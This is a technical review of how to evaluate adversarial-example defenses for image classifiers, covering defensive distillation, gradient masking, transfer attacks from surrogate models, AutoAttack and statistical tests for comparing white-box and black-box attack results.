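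The new attacks succeeded on 100% of images on MNIST and CIFAR-10 models distilled at T = 100, under each of three measures of perturbation size. An attack without a fixed budget can always succeed by making large changes, so the distances matter more than the success rate. On MNIST, the mean ℓ∞ change was 0.14 for the easiest target class and 0.25 for the hardest, both below the budget of 0.3 at which direct FGSM had succeeded less than 1.5% of the time. The attacks needed slightly larger changes on distilled networks than on undistilled ones under two measures, and about the same under the third.

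Carlini and Wagner also tested the claim that a higher temperature gives more protection. In the original evaluation, JSMA's success rate fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner saw the same rapid decline when they reran JSMA. With their ℓ2 attack, however, temperature had no visible effect on the mean distance to an adversarial example (correlation −0.05). If distillation had smoothed the model in a way that mattered for security, that distance should have grown with temperature. This is strong evidence against the smoothing explanation, at least on MNIST.

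### FGSM after the repair

One result does not fit the saturation explanation. Dividing the logits by T returns the network to the form in which it was trained, and the gradients stop rounding to zero. According to Carlini and Wagner, this change also makes L-BFGS, an older iterative optimization attack, work again. But when they made the same change for FGSM, distillation remained effective, and they wrote, "We are unable to explain this phenomenon." They cite Papernot and McDaniel's FGSM experiment at this point, although that report doesn't describe dividing the logits during an attack.

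They give no success rate for the repaired FGSM, so it is hard to tell how much needs explaining. FGSM may partly have failed because it is a weak attack. On their undistilled MNIST model, it reached a randomly chosen target class on only 42% of images and never reached the hardest class. A distilled model's gradient might also be unreliable over a full-sized step, as it is in FGSM-trained models. That would fit the success of the iterative attacks after the same repair, but nobody seems to have tested it.

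Ross and Doshi-Velez provide the nearest later evidence. They did not divide the logits, but they ran a one-step attack that lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class. In the two-class example, the gradient of that loss is

$$\nabla_x\big(-\log p_{\text{wrong}}\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}\,\nabla_x d$$

The fraction is now close to 1 when d is large, so the gradient does not vanish as long as the software computes the loss from the logits without first rounding the wrong class's probability to zero. With this loss, the gradients no longer vanished and the distilled models were as vulnerable as the others. A single gradient step can therefore fool a distilled model. Saturation thus seems to explain most of the distilled models' apparent robustness here, but it doesn't explain Carlini and Wagner's result, because the two experiments used different losses, temperatures and networks.

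An evaluator can repair a white-box attack and still overestimate a defense. Someone who noticed the zero gradients, divided the logits by T and reran FGSM would have seen the defense hold, and might have concluded that the model was robust. But the transfer attack had already found errors that the repaired FGSM missed.

### High-confidence adversarial examples

A transfer attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. With κ = 0, the ℓ2 attack stops raising the target class's logit on the surrogate once it matches the highest other logit, so the resulting image lies just past the surrogate's decision boundary. The defended model's boundary is slightly different, so that model may still classify the image correctly. Raising κ forces the attack to continue until the target's logit leads by κ, which provides a margin for the difference between the two boundaries. Carlini and Wagner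 call the resulting images high-confidence adversarial examples.

Carlini and Wagner first measured transfer between two ordinary MNIST models, each trained on half the data. The success rate rose steadily with κ and levelled off near 100% at about κ = 20. When the target was a distilled model, the rate reached 100% only at κ = 40. In *EAD*, Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017) repeated the distilled experiment, counting a success only if the distilled model chose the attacker's target class. They compared Carlini and Wagner's attack, an iterated version of FGSM, and their own elastic-net attack (EAD), which adds a penalty on the sum of absolute pixel changes.

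| Target | Attack run on the undefended surrogate | κ at best result | Transfer success | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack | about 20 | near 100% | Carlini and Wagner |
| Distilled, T = 100 | Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack | 40 | 100% | Carlini and Wagner |
| Distilled, T = 100 | Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack | 40 | nearly 88% | Chen and colleagues |
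| Distilled, T = 100 | EAD | 50 | nearly 99% | Chen and colleagues |
| Distilled, T = 100 | Iterated FGSM | none | under 2% | Chen and colleagues |

An evaluator who stopped at κ = 20 because that was enough for an ordinary target would underestimate how well the attack transfers to the distilled one. At κ = 0, none of Chen and colleagues' attacks transferred well. Their iterated FGSM has no confidence setting, and they used the smallest perturbation that fooled the surrogate. The transferred attack succeeded less than 2% of the time, about as rarely as direct FGSM. Someone who ran only those two attacks would see no clear reversal, even though other transfer attacks break the model almost completely. Papernot and colleagues probably avoided this problem because plain FGSM always uses the whole perturbation budget, even when a smaller change would have fooled the surrogate.

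Setting κ too high also causes failures, because the optimizer may no longer find an example that reaches the required margin, even on the surrogate. *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports the same pattern for another attack on a model distilled at T = 100, where success peaks at nearly 98% and declines once κ passes 50. The useful range also depends on the surrogate, since κ is a difference between its logits. On a distilled surrogate, whose logits are about 100 times larger, κ = 40 would be a very small margin.

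Higher-confidence adversarial examples usually require larger perturbations, and these transfer experiments did not limit perturbations to a fixed budget. They show that distillation does not stop adversarial examples from transferring, but they don't measure a distilled model's robust accuracy at a particular ε. An evaluator can measure that by raising κ as far as the budget allows and discarding any image whose perturbation exceeds it. Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone who proposes a defense build high-confidence examples on an undefended model and show that they fail to transfer.

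### The revised defense

Papernot and McDaniel (2017), who invented defensive distillation, acknowledged in *Extending Defensive Distillation* that the original method masks gradients and that both transfer attacks and optimization attacks evade it. Their revised version keeps the temperature at 1 throughout. It runs the first network 20 times on each training image with random neurons switched off, measures how much the logits vary, and trains the second network to assign uncertain inputs to an extra "outlier" class.

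This time they included transfer attacks in the evaluation. They trained surrogates with the same architecture and data as the defended model, some with the defense and some without, and ran three kinds of attack on each. Misclassification rates were similar to those under direct attack, which suggested to them that the new version was less likely to mask its gradients. The undefended surrogates matter most here, because a defended one may share the defense's gradient problems and produce weak perturbations. Papernot and McDaniel tested only on MNIST and call their experiments preliminary. One of the direct attacks, a Carlini and Wagner-style optimization attack, still evaded the revised defense with κ between 2 and 2.5.

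## Setting up a fair comparison

The high-confidence transfer attacks on distilled models had no fixed perturbation budget, so their near-perfect success rates can't fairly be compared with those of direct FGSM at ε = 0.3. Mismatches like this are common. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) write that many assessments rely on mismatched models, unverified attack code and uneven computing budgets. Before interpreting a reversal, an evaluator has to give both attacks the same task and make sure the white-box attack is strong.

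### What has to match

| What both attacks must share | Mismatch that can create a false reversal | Mismatch that can hide a real one |
|---|---|---|
| Norm and ε | The black-box attack has a larger budget | The white-box attack has a larger budget |
| Test inputs | The black-box attack runs on easier images | The white-box attack runs on easier images |
| Goal | Only the white-box attack has to reach a chosen class | Only the black-box attack has to reach a chosen class |
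| Rule for counting success | PGD counts only if its last step fools the model | A transferred image counts only if the model is confidently wrong |
| Randomness in the defense | One lucky wrong answer counts for the query attack | One lucky wrong answer counts for PGD |
| Inputs already misclassified | Only the black-box figure includes them | Only the white-box figure includes them |

The safest way to check the budget is to save the images that each attack produces and measure their distance from the originals. Checking the value of ε in the code is not enough, because some software applies it after rescaling the pixels. Both sets of images should then go through the complete defended model, including its preprocessing.

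Papers often give attacks different goals. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) explains that most researchers choose the goal that makes their result stronger. Those proposing an attack try to make the model predict a chosen class, since an attack that does this has also caused an error. Those proposing a defense let the attacker cause any error, since a model that resists this also resists targeted attacks. If an evaluator takes the white-box success rate from an attack paper and the black-box rate from a defense paper, the black-box attack may look stronger only because its goal was easier.

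PGD can also discard adversarial examples it has already found. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) found that the PGD code in four popular libraries returned the image from the last step even when only an earlier one had fooled the model. On one defense, this discarded successful attacks on 23% of the test images. A query attack that stops at its first success avoids this problem, which makes it more likely to appear to beat PGD.

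AutoAttack can cause the opposite error. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced this set of three gradient attacks and one query attack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Pintor and colleagues point out that it returns the original image when it finds no adversarial example. If an evaluator runs it on a surrogate and passes the output to the defended model, some of those images are unperturbed, which makes transfer look weaker than it is.

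Randomized defenses need particular care because a query attack can succeed by chance. Suppose a model misclassifies an image 1% of the time. An attack that makes 100 queries has a 63% chance of getting at least one error, and with 5,000 queries an error is almost certain, even if the attack has made no progress. The evaluator should therefore classify the final image from each attack several more times. Croce and Hein do this five times and average the results. During the search, they average 20 gradients for each step of the gradient attack and 20 outputs for each decision of the query attack. Carlini and colleagues also suggest fixing the randomness to a single value. If the attack still fails, it probably has a fault.

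Carlini and colleagues note that papers disagree on whether an adversarial example can start from an image the model already misclassifies. Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly, and the white-box attack breaks 400 of those while the black-box attack breaks 350. White-box success is 50% if measured as a share of the correctly classified images, but the black-box result is 55% if measured as total error, which includes the 200 images the model misclassifies without any attack. The black-box attack then appears stronger even though it broke fewer images.

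In a transfer test, the surrogate, like the defended model, can misclassify the original image. An attack on the surrogate may then stop immediately and return an almost unchanged image. One way to avoid this is to test only images that both models classify correctly. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (Reddy, Pant and colleagues, 2020) partly applied this restriction when testing two defenses modeled on primate vision. One samples each image densely around a fixation point and more thinly further out, as the retina does, and averages the outputs from five such points. The other, the "cortical" model, uses crops of several sizes around each point. The surrogate was an ordinary ResNet, and the images came from ten ImageNet classes. Both attacks used five PGD steps toward a chosen wrong class.

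At ε = 0.005, the retinal model kept 56.1% accuracy under direct PGD and 93.3% under the transfer attack, and the cortical model kept 54.9% and 88.7%. At ε = 0.5, direct PGD brought both models to 0%, while the transfer attack left them at 18.1% and 26.2%, respectively. Reddy and colleagues took this as a sign that the defenses do not obfuscate their gradients.

Only the direct attack was restricted to images that both models classified correctly. The transfer attack used images that the ResNet classified correctly, whether or not the defended model did too. The published decimals at ε = 0.005 fit 173 or 346 images for the direct attack and 195 or 390 for transfer, so the two sets can't have been the same. This mismatch favors the black-box attack, so it does not explain a white-box win of more than 30 points. The transfer attack may have achieved even less than the figures suggest, because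 the retinal model misclassifies 9.8% of clean images, and such errors could account for much of its 6.7% error under transfer. The test is therefore weak evidence against masking, since a transfer attack that barely works on the defended model would lose to direct PGD with or without masking.

### How strong the white-box attack must be

The two attacks don't need equal compute budgets. A successful black-box attack lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy no matter how many queries it used. But if the white-box attack ran for only ten steps, the black-box attack doing better shows little about the defense's gradients.

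A white-box attack has to target the complete defense. Pintor and colleagues re-examined a defense that compresses each image as a JPEG before classifying it, a step with no usable gradient. The original evaluation attacked the model without the compression, which makes it a transfer attack. When Pintor and colleagues repeated that attack, robust accuracy was 74%. It fell to about 1% when they approximated the missing gradients and optimized PGD for confident errors.

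On CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, Carlini and colleagues expect gradient attacks to converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, and they suggest at least ten random starting points. The gradient attacks in AutoAttack take 100 steps per run, as does PGD in *Auto-ART* (2026), a recent framework for automated testing. Using fewer steps can have little effect on the results. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used 40 steps on a quarter of the test images, left out one of AutoAttack's gradient attacks, and got accuracies only about 0.5 percentage points above those on the public leaderboard. On other models, the number of steps matters much more. In tests by Pintor and colleagues, an ensemble defense had 48% accuracy against PGD with ten steps and 0% with 100.

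More steps do not help much if their size is wrong. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size soon stops making progress, so they built Auto-PGD, which adjusts the step size as it runs. The attack begins with steps of 2ε and reviews its progress at set checkpoints. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and continues from the best image so far. With the usual cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of six PGD variants on 32 of 43 models. Most of the exceptions were models with masked gradients, where PGD did best with constant steps of 2ε and worked more like a random search. A very large fixed step size is therefore worth trying as well.

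The attack also needs more than one loss. Cross-entropy fails when the softmax saturates, as it does in distilled models. Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\text{DLR} = \frac{\max_{j \neq y} z_j \; - \; z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged, so an attack using this loss won't miss an error just because the logits are enormous. When Pintor and colleagues attacked a distilled model with Auto-PGD, its accuracy was 99% when the attack used cross-entropy and 0% when it used DLR. But DLR was the weaker loss against a defense that rejects suspicious inputs, where it left 68% accuracy, compared with 3% for cross-entropy.

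Using only one of these losses can produce a large reversal. On one CIFAR-10 model, Croce and Hein measured 89.48% robust accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 35.82% under AutoAttack's query attack. Auto-PGD with DLR reduced it to 0.00%. An evaluator who ran only the first two attacks would have seen a reversal of more than 50 points and still overestimated the model's robust accuracy by more than 35 points.

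AutoAttack uses the DLR loss to target each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn, and counts any error as a success. This targeted attack lowered robust accuracy further than the untargeted version on 35 of 36 CIFAR and ImageNet models, in one case by more than 12 points. AutoAttack also runs FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses a decision boundary.

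The evaluator then has to check that each attack has converged. Pintor and colleagues track the best loss found so far, L̂, and ask how much of the total progress came in the last ten of n steps:

$$D = \frac{\big|\hat L^{(n)} - \hat L^{(n-10)}\big|}{\max_i \hat L^{(i)} - \min_i \hat L^{(i)}}$$

If D is 1% or more, the attack needs more steps or a different step size. For example, if an attack moved the loss by 2.0 in total, including 0.1 in the last ten steps, D is 5% and the attack stopped too early. A cruder test from Carlini and colleagues is to double the number of steps and see whether the success rate rises.

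Convergence does not rule out gradient masking, because an attack with no gradient to follow also stops improving. *MemLoss* (2025) found that adding steps and restarts to PGD barely lowered its model's robust accuracy, and concluded that the result was free of gradient obfuscation. This check alone does not support that conclusion.

A sweep over ε can catch some of these cases. Attack success should rise with the budget, and at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 the attacker can turn any image solid gray, so no model can do better than guessing. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), an iterative cross-entropy attack left a ResNet-20 with 16% accuracy even when every pixel could take any value, so something was clearly wrong with the attack.

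Pintor and colleagues ran unbounded attacks on six published defenses, using ten images for each, and the attacks failed on at least two of the ten images for every defense. They call all six evaluations unreliable. This seems too harsh for at least one of the models, since Croce and Hein found that all four AutoAttack components together lowered its robust accuracy by only 0.01 points more than the best one did. Gradients can be useful to an attack within 8/255 but not at larger distances. A failed unbounded attack is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how wrong the reported robust accuracy is at the original budget.

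### Comparing the attacks image by image

Evaluators often compare only the totals. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, argues that its defense doesn't obfuscate gradients partly because AutoAttack's query attack left higher accuracy than each of the gradient attacks. Totals can hide a problem. Suppose that a model classifies all 1,000 test images correctly before any attack, and that the two attacks give these results:

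| | Black-box attack succeeds | Black-box attack fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box attack succeeds | 290 | 110 | 400 |
| White-box attack fails | 60 | 540 | 600 |
| Total | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |

As expected, the white-box attack succeeds on more images than the black-box attack, 400 compared with 350. But 60 of those 350 images are misclassified only under the black-box attack. An attacker who can use both methods therefore succeeds on 460 images, so robust accuracy is at most 54%, not the 60% measured with the white-box attack alone. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting this combined figure, which counts an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. They add that a model with useful gradients should have very few images on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds.

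A small remainder is normal because attacks take different paths, and if the nearest error lies close to the edge of the budget, one attack may reach it and another may not. On the 15 most robust of Croce and Hein's 25 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, combining all four attacks lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.30 points compared with the best gradient attack alone. So for every 1,000 test images, the query attack broke at most 3 that this gradient attack had missed. On a model whose published robust accuracy was 40 points too high, combining the attacks lowered robust accuracy by 2.17 points. A remainder of 60 in 1,000 is large compared with both figures.

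The remainder also depends on how thorough the white-box attack was, which the evaluator can measure by rerunning it from new random starts. If the second run breaks about 60 images that the first one missed, the attack needs more restarts. If it breaks only five, and the black-box attack still adds nearly 60, then luck with starting points isn't the explanation, and masking becomes more likely. As another control, the evaluator can run both attacks on an undefended model of the same architecture. If the remainder is just as large there, the defense probably isn't causing it.

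The number of attempts also matters. A set of 20 black-box transfer attacks gets 20 chances at each image. Their combined successes give a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, but comparing them with a single white-box run is a poor way to judge whether the model masks its gradients.

### How large a gap has to be

The bound of 54% needs no significance test as a statement about those 1,000 images. A test is necessary when the evaluator wants to claim that one attack is stronger on images of this kind in general. McNemar's test suits this because both attacks ran on the same images. It ignores the images on which the attacks agree and uses the number that only the black-box attack broke, n_B, and the number that only the white-box attack broke, n_W:

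$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n_B - n_W)^2}{n_B + n_W}$$

If the attacks were equally strong, each would have a 50% chance of being the one that succeeded on any of these images, and χ² would exceed 3.84 less than 5% of the time. In the example, χ² = (60 − 110)² / 170 = 14.7, so the white-box attack is significantly stronger overall. The 60 images are still a warning, because the test compares only the totals.

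To judge a reversal, the evaluator needs to know how large a gap chance could produce. If the attacks are equally strong and disagree on a share d of N images, the standard error of the gap between their success rates is √(d/N). With d = 17% and N = 1,000, as in the example, that is 1.3 percentage points, and the gap has to be about twice that to be unlikely to be due to chance. The last column shows the gap needed if each attack ran on its own separate set of N images, with success rates near 40%.

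| Test images | Standard error, same images | Gap needed, same images | Gap needed, separate images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.1 points | 8.1 points | 13.6 points |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 2.6 points | 4.3 points |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 0.8 points | 1.4 points |

With 100 images the formula is only approximate, and an exact binomial test is better. The attacks would disagree on 17 images, and those would have to split at least 13 to 4, a gap of 9 points, for the difference to be significant. Pintor and colleagues used 100 images per model, which was enough to detect the collapses they were looking for but would miss a modest reversal. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran AutoAttack on 1,024 images.

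Testing many surrogates raises the risk of a false alarm. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one spurious result is 64%. The true risk is lower because transfer attacks from different surrogates often succeed on the same images. The evaluator should still either use a stricter threshold or confirm the best surrogate on new images.

A fixed threshold can't replace this calculation. *Auto-ART* screens models using a threshold of 0.15 for the discrepancy between white-box and black-box attacks. If that means 15 percentage points of attack success, the screen would miss both ImageNet reversals, which were just under 10 points on 10,000 images.

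A statistically significant gap can also be too small to matter. An example is the 0.4-point gap on the MNIST model that Papernot and colleagues trained and attacked at ε = 0.3. If they used all 10,000 MNIST test images, transfer succeeded on 131 and direct FGSM on 91. χ² would be 7.2 even if the two attacks never succeeded on the same image, and any overlap would make it larger. The reversal would be significant, but it would lower the bound on robust accuracy by only 0.4 points if the evaluator used the transfer result alone, and by at most 1.31 points if the evaluator combined both attacks.

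## Choosing surrogate models that make the test informative

A transfer attack is comparable with PGD when both use the same budget, goal and test images, but its strength depends mostly on the surrogate.

A good surrogate has gradients that produce strong perturbations, and it shares enough weaknesses with the defended model for those perturbations to transfer. If either condition isn't met, a failed transfer attack is uninformative.

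### How closely the two models have to agree

Suppose the attacker runs FGSM on the surrogate. Let g_s be the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the original image and g_d the gradient of the defended model's loss. For a small ε, the attack changes the defended model's loss by about

$$\Delta J \;\approx\; \varepsilon \sum_i \text{sign}(g_{s,i})\, g_{d,i} \;=\; (2p-1)\,\varepsilon\,\lVert g_d\rVert_1$$

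Here p is the share of pixels on which the two gradients have the same sign, with each pixel weighted by the size of g_d there. If p is 1, the transfer attack raises the loss as much as direct FGSM does. At 0.6 it raises the loss a fifth as much, at 0.55 a tenth as much, and at 0.5 not at all. A surrogate can be wrong about the sign at almost half the pixels and still raise the loss, but a small drop in agreement makes the attack much weaker.

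This calculation works only if the defended model's loss is close to linear near the image. If the model masks its gradients, g_d may be zero or misleading, and p can be low even with an excellent surrogate. An evaluator therefore has to try several kinds of surrogate, chosen by how the models were built rather than by how well their gradients match.

| Surrogate | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
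|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, trained without the defense | Errors of ordinary models that the defense hides but doesn't remove | Fails if the defense has changed which perturbations work |
| Classifier behind a preprocessing defense | Preprocessing that does little except block gradients | The preprocessing may remove these perturbations but not ones designed to survive it |
| Independently trained copy with the defense | Errors that come from this way of training | The copy may mask its own gradients and produce weak perturbations |
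| PGD-trained model | Errors that remain after adversarial training | Often misses the weaknesses of ordinary models |
| Model trained on the defended model's answers | Errors that follow from the defended model's decision boundaries | May agree on ordinary images but not on perturbed ones |
| Ensemble of different architectures | Errors that many kinds of model share | Misses errors peculiar to the defended model |

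### Undefended models and copies of the defense

The obvious first surrogate is the same architecture trained on the same data without the defense. It usually has good gradients, and it differs from the model under test only in the defense. Undistilled surrogates of this kind exposed defensive distillation.

For a defense that processes the image before classifying it, the classifier alone can serve as the surrogate, so the evaluator doesn't need to train anything. Athalye and colleagues used the same approach against a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, which measures how far an input lies from its neighbors. They built high-confidence adversarial examples on the original classifier, ignoring the detector, and the detector failed to catch them.

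A failed attack from this surrogate is much harder to interpret. PixelDefend, another defense from the same study, uses a generative model to "purify" each image before classification, and its developers claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues found that an attack was completely ineffective if it replaced the purifier with a simple stand-in throughout, which amounts to transfer from an undefended surrogate. When they ran the real purifier and used the stand-in only to compute gradients, accuracy fell to 9%. An evaluator who relied on the failed transfer would have missed almost all of the model's errors.

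A second copy of the defended model, trained from a different random start, should share more of that model's errors than any undefended network. The copy works well as a surrogate if the defense leaves the gradients usable. Madry and colleagues, who developed PGD training, transferred attacks to their model from ordinary networks and from independently trained copies. Athalye and colleagues note that this evaluation covered every warning sign on their list, and their own attacks did not invalidate Madry and colleagues' claims.

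If the defense does mask gradients, the copy probably masks them too and produces weak perturbations, as the FGSM-trained ImageNet networks did. The transfer and direct attacks can then both fail for the same reason, which may look like robustness.

### Thermometer encoding and a PGD-trained surrogate

Thermometer encoding is a defense that replaces each pixel value x with a row of l ones and zeros:

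$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With ten levels, a pixel value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel almost never flips a digit, so ordinary PGD has no gradient to follow. The developers therefore designed an iterative attack that works on the encoded values, logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA). They trained a CIFAR-10 network on examples generated by seven steps of this attack, and it kept 80% accuracy under LS-PGA at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031.

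They also ran a transfer attack from a standard adversarially trained model without the encoding. That cut accuracy to 67%, 13 points below the white-box figure. Athalye and colleagues took the reversal as a sign that the encoding breaks the gradient. They then attacked the network directly, replacing each hard threshold with a smooth ramp when computing gradients, and accuracy dropped to 30%.

So the transfer attack correctly showed that 80% was too high, but its bound was still 37 points above the accuracy under a better white-box attack. The encoding may even have done harm, since Athalye and colleagues give 47% accuracy for a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model without it. They attribute the difference to training the encoded model against a comparatively weak attack.

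The surrogate in this case met both conditions. It took raw pixels, so gradients could reach them, and Athalye and colleagues don't believe that PGD training obfuscates gradients. The thermometer model had also been adversarially trained, so it had probably learned to resist many of the perturbations that fool ordinary networks. Attacking an undefended surrogate would have produced mostly those perturbations. The PGD-trained surrogate also resisted them, so attacks on it had to use different ones. This explanation is an inference from one result, but later experiments on other models support it.

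### Matching the surrogate to a robust model

Most research on transfer attacks uses undefended targets. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested robust targets and varied the surrogate. They attacked ImageNet models at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, using either an ordinary WideResNet-101-2 or an adversarially trained version of it as the surrogate.

The table gives success rates for two of their attacks. GHOST varies the surrogate's internal connections during the attack, so the perturbation has to fool many slightly different networks. BASES uses an ensemble of surrogates and adjusts their weights based on the target's outputs, which makes it partly a query attack. Swin-L is a large, adversarially trained transformer that processes an image as a set of patches.

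| Attack | Target | Ordinary surrogates | Robust surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GHOST | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 49.36% | 17.95% |
| GHOST | Swin-L | 0.53% | 8.16% |
| BASES | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 81.08% | 17.94% |
| BASES | Swin-L | 1.26% | 12.55% |

Averaged across all the attacks, robust surrogates lowered success by about 35 points on the ordinary target and raised it by about 6.5 points on robust targets. The BASES result on Swin-L probably overstates the effect of robustness itself, because the robust ensemble included Swin-B, a smaller model from the same family, trained by the same researchers. GHOST used only the WideResNet as its surrogate, and its success rate still rose about fifteenfold.

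AutoAttack succeeded on about 26% of images against Swin-L, while no black-box attack with ordinary surrogates exceeded 1.3%. This wide lead is very weak evidence that the gradients are fine, because attacks with ordinary surrogates do almost nothing to other robust models either. With robust surrogates, the gap narrows to about 26% against 12.6%. The white-box attack still wins, and its lead is better evidence because these black-box attacks can sometimes fool a robust model.

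Djilani and colleagues also compared gradients on 1,000 images. Robust targets had gradients more similar to those of robust surrogates than to those of ordinary surrogates, even when the models had very different architectures and sizes. This comparison makes sense because AutoAttack can use these targets' gradients.

It is less clear how robust the surrogate has to be. *RobustBlack* covers only strongly defended surrogates and leaves open how well models trained on milder perturbations would work. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used each one to attack all the others with nine methods. The correlation between a surrogate's robustness and its transfer success was between −0.5 and 0.5 for every method, and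 the paper concludes that robustness is not a significant factor.

The two results are compatible because every surrogate in the CIFAR-10 study was defended, whereas *RobustBlack* compares defended surrogates with undefended ones. Adversarial training may matter a lot even if further gains in robustness matter little. The CIFAR-10 study could also easily have missed a moderate relationship, because with only ten surrogates, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level.

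The test should include an ordinary surrogate even when it has a robust one. *RobustBlack* includes a defense that mixes the outputs of a robust model and an ordinary model. This defense ranked second of the nine under AutoAttack, yet several transfer attacks from ordinary surrogates succeeded on it more often than on models with much simpler adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary model in the mixture has the same weaknesses as the ordinary surrogates. A test that used only robust surrogates could have missed this vulnerability.

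The surrogate's architecture also affects how well attacks transfer. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), attacks made on transformer surrogates transferred significantly better than those made on convolutional ones to MLP-Mixer and ResMLP, which lack the usual convolutional filters and work on image patches, as transformers do.

### Training a surrogate on the defended model's answers

Instead of guessing which existing network resembles the defended model, an evaluator can train one to imitate it. Papernot and colleagues designed their method for an attacker who sees only predicted labels and has very few images. It works as follows:

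1. Collect a small starting set of images, such as ten of each digit.
2. Choose an architecture that suits the task, such as a convolutional network for images.
3. Ask the defended model to label every image in the set.
4. Train the surrogate from scratch on those labels.
5. Make a new image from each image in the set by moving it a short distance in a direction that changes the surrogate's output, add the new images to the set, and return to step 3.

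The fifth step is called Jacobian-based dataset augmentation. Let O(x) be the label that the defended model gives to x, and let J_F(x)[O(x)] be the gradient of the surrogate's output for that label. If S_ρ is the set after ρ rounds, the next set is

$$S_{\rho+1} = \big\{\, x + \lambda \cdot \text{sign}\big(J_F(x)[O(x)]\big) : x \in S_\rho \,\big\} \cup S_\rho$$

The step size λ was 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The method aims to place queries where the surrogate's output is changing, since those queries are the most informative about the defended model's decision boundaries. When random noise was used instead to create the query points, the surrogates failed to learn the task.

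The surrogate's training set doubles every round, so n starting images require n·2^ρ queries over ρ rounds. In the attack on MetaMind, Papernot and colleagues drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad and used 6,400 queries over six rounds. Their surrogate classified only 67.00% of MNIST test images correctly, but 78.72% of the adversarial examples built on it fooled MetaMind's model at ε = 0.3. Accuracy is a poor way to choose between surrogates. On German traffic signs, adversarial examples built on a surrogate with 60.12% accuracy transferred as well as or better than those built on two surrogates with 71.42%.

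Two changes make the method more efficient. One reverses the sign of λ every few rounds, because repeated steps in the same direction eventually push pixels out of their allowed range. The other, reservoir sampling, limits the growth of the set by extending only κ randomly chosen images per round after the first σ rounds. The number of queries becomes n·2^σ + κ(ρ − σ). With n = 100, σ = 3, κ = 400 and ρ = 10 rounds, that is 3,600 queries instead of 102,400.

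Papernot and colleagues measured how often neural-network surrogates agreed with five kinds of MNIST classifier on test images after nine rounds.

| Model being imitated | Basic method | With alternating steps | With alternating steps and sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 78.01% | 89.28% | 82.90% |
| Logistic regression | 82.17% | 89.16% | 83.33% |
| Support vector machine | 79.68% | 83.79% | 77.22% |
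| Nearest neighbors | 81.83% | 85.67% | 82.46% |
| Decision tree | 62.75% | 61.10% | 48.62% |

Nearest-neighbor classifiers and decision trees have no useful gradient. A surrogate can still copy a nearest-neighbor classifier fairly well, but it does much worse on a decision tree, perhaps because the tree's output jumps abruptly. A defense that makes a model's predictions erratic may be hard to copy for the same reason.

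An evaluator looking for a reversal should choose the surrogate's architecture carefully. Papernot and colleagues tested nine architectures, and at ε = 0.4 their transfer success ranged from 43.48% to 75.74%. The best was an exact copy of the target's architecture, and the largest drop came from removing all the convolutional layers. If direct PGD had succeeded on 60% of images, some of these surrogates would have produced a reversal and others would not. The paper concludes that the surrogate's architecture has limited impact, which is reasonable for an attacker who only needs some attacks to work.

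An evaluator usually has the defended model and its training data, so queries take only computing time. The evaluator has no reason to start the surrogate's training from only 100 images or to discard the defended model's output probabilities.

### When an accurate imitation is still a poor match

A surrogate can imitate the defended model well on test images and still produce adversarial examples that fail to fool it. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, studied generative classifiers, which learn how probable an image is under each class and pick the class that fits best, whereas ordinary classifiers only learn to tell the classes apart. To check for gradient masking, Li et al. trained convolutional surrogates on the labels that the generative classifiers assigned.

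Training the surrogates on MNIST started from 2,000 images and used 64,000 queries, and the surrogates reached about 96% accuracy. In a second version, the surrogates learned from the original training data and the defended model's probabilities. PGD fooled the surrogates almost 100% of the time at ε = 0.2 and above. The table gives the accuracy of four generative classifier designs under attack at ε = 0.3. In the last column, the perturbations come from another generative classifier, GBY for the GFZ row and GFZ for the other rows.

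| Defended model | Direct PGD | Surrogate trained on labels | Surrogate trained on probabilities | Another generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFZ | 7.7% | 61.9% | 51.1% | 24.4% |
| GBZ | 30.8% | 66.8% | 50.6% | 28.6% |
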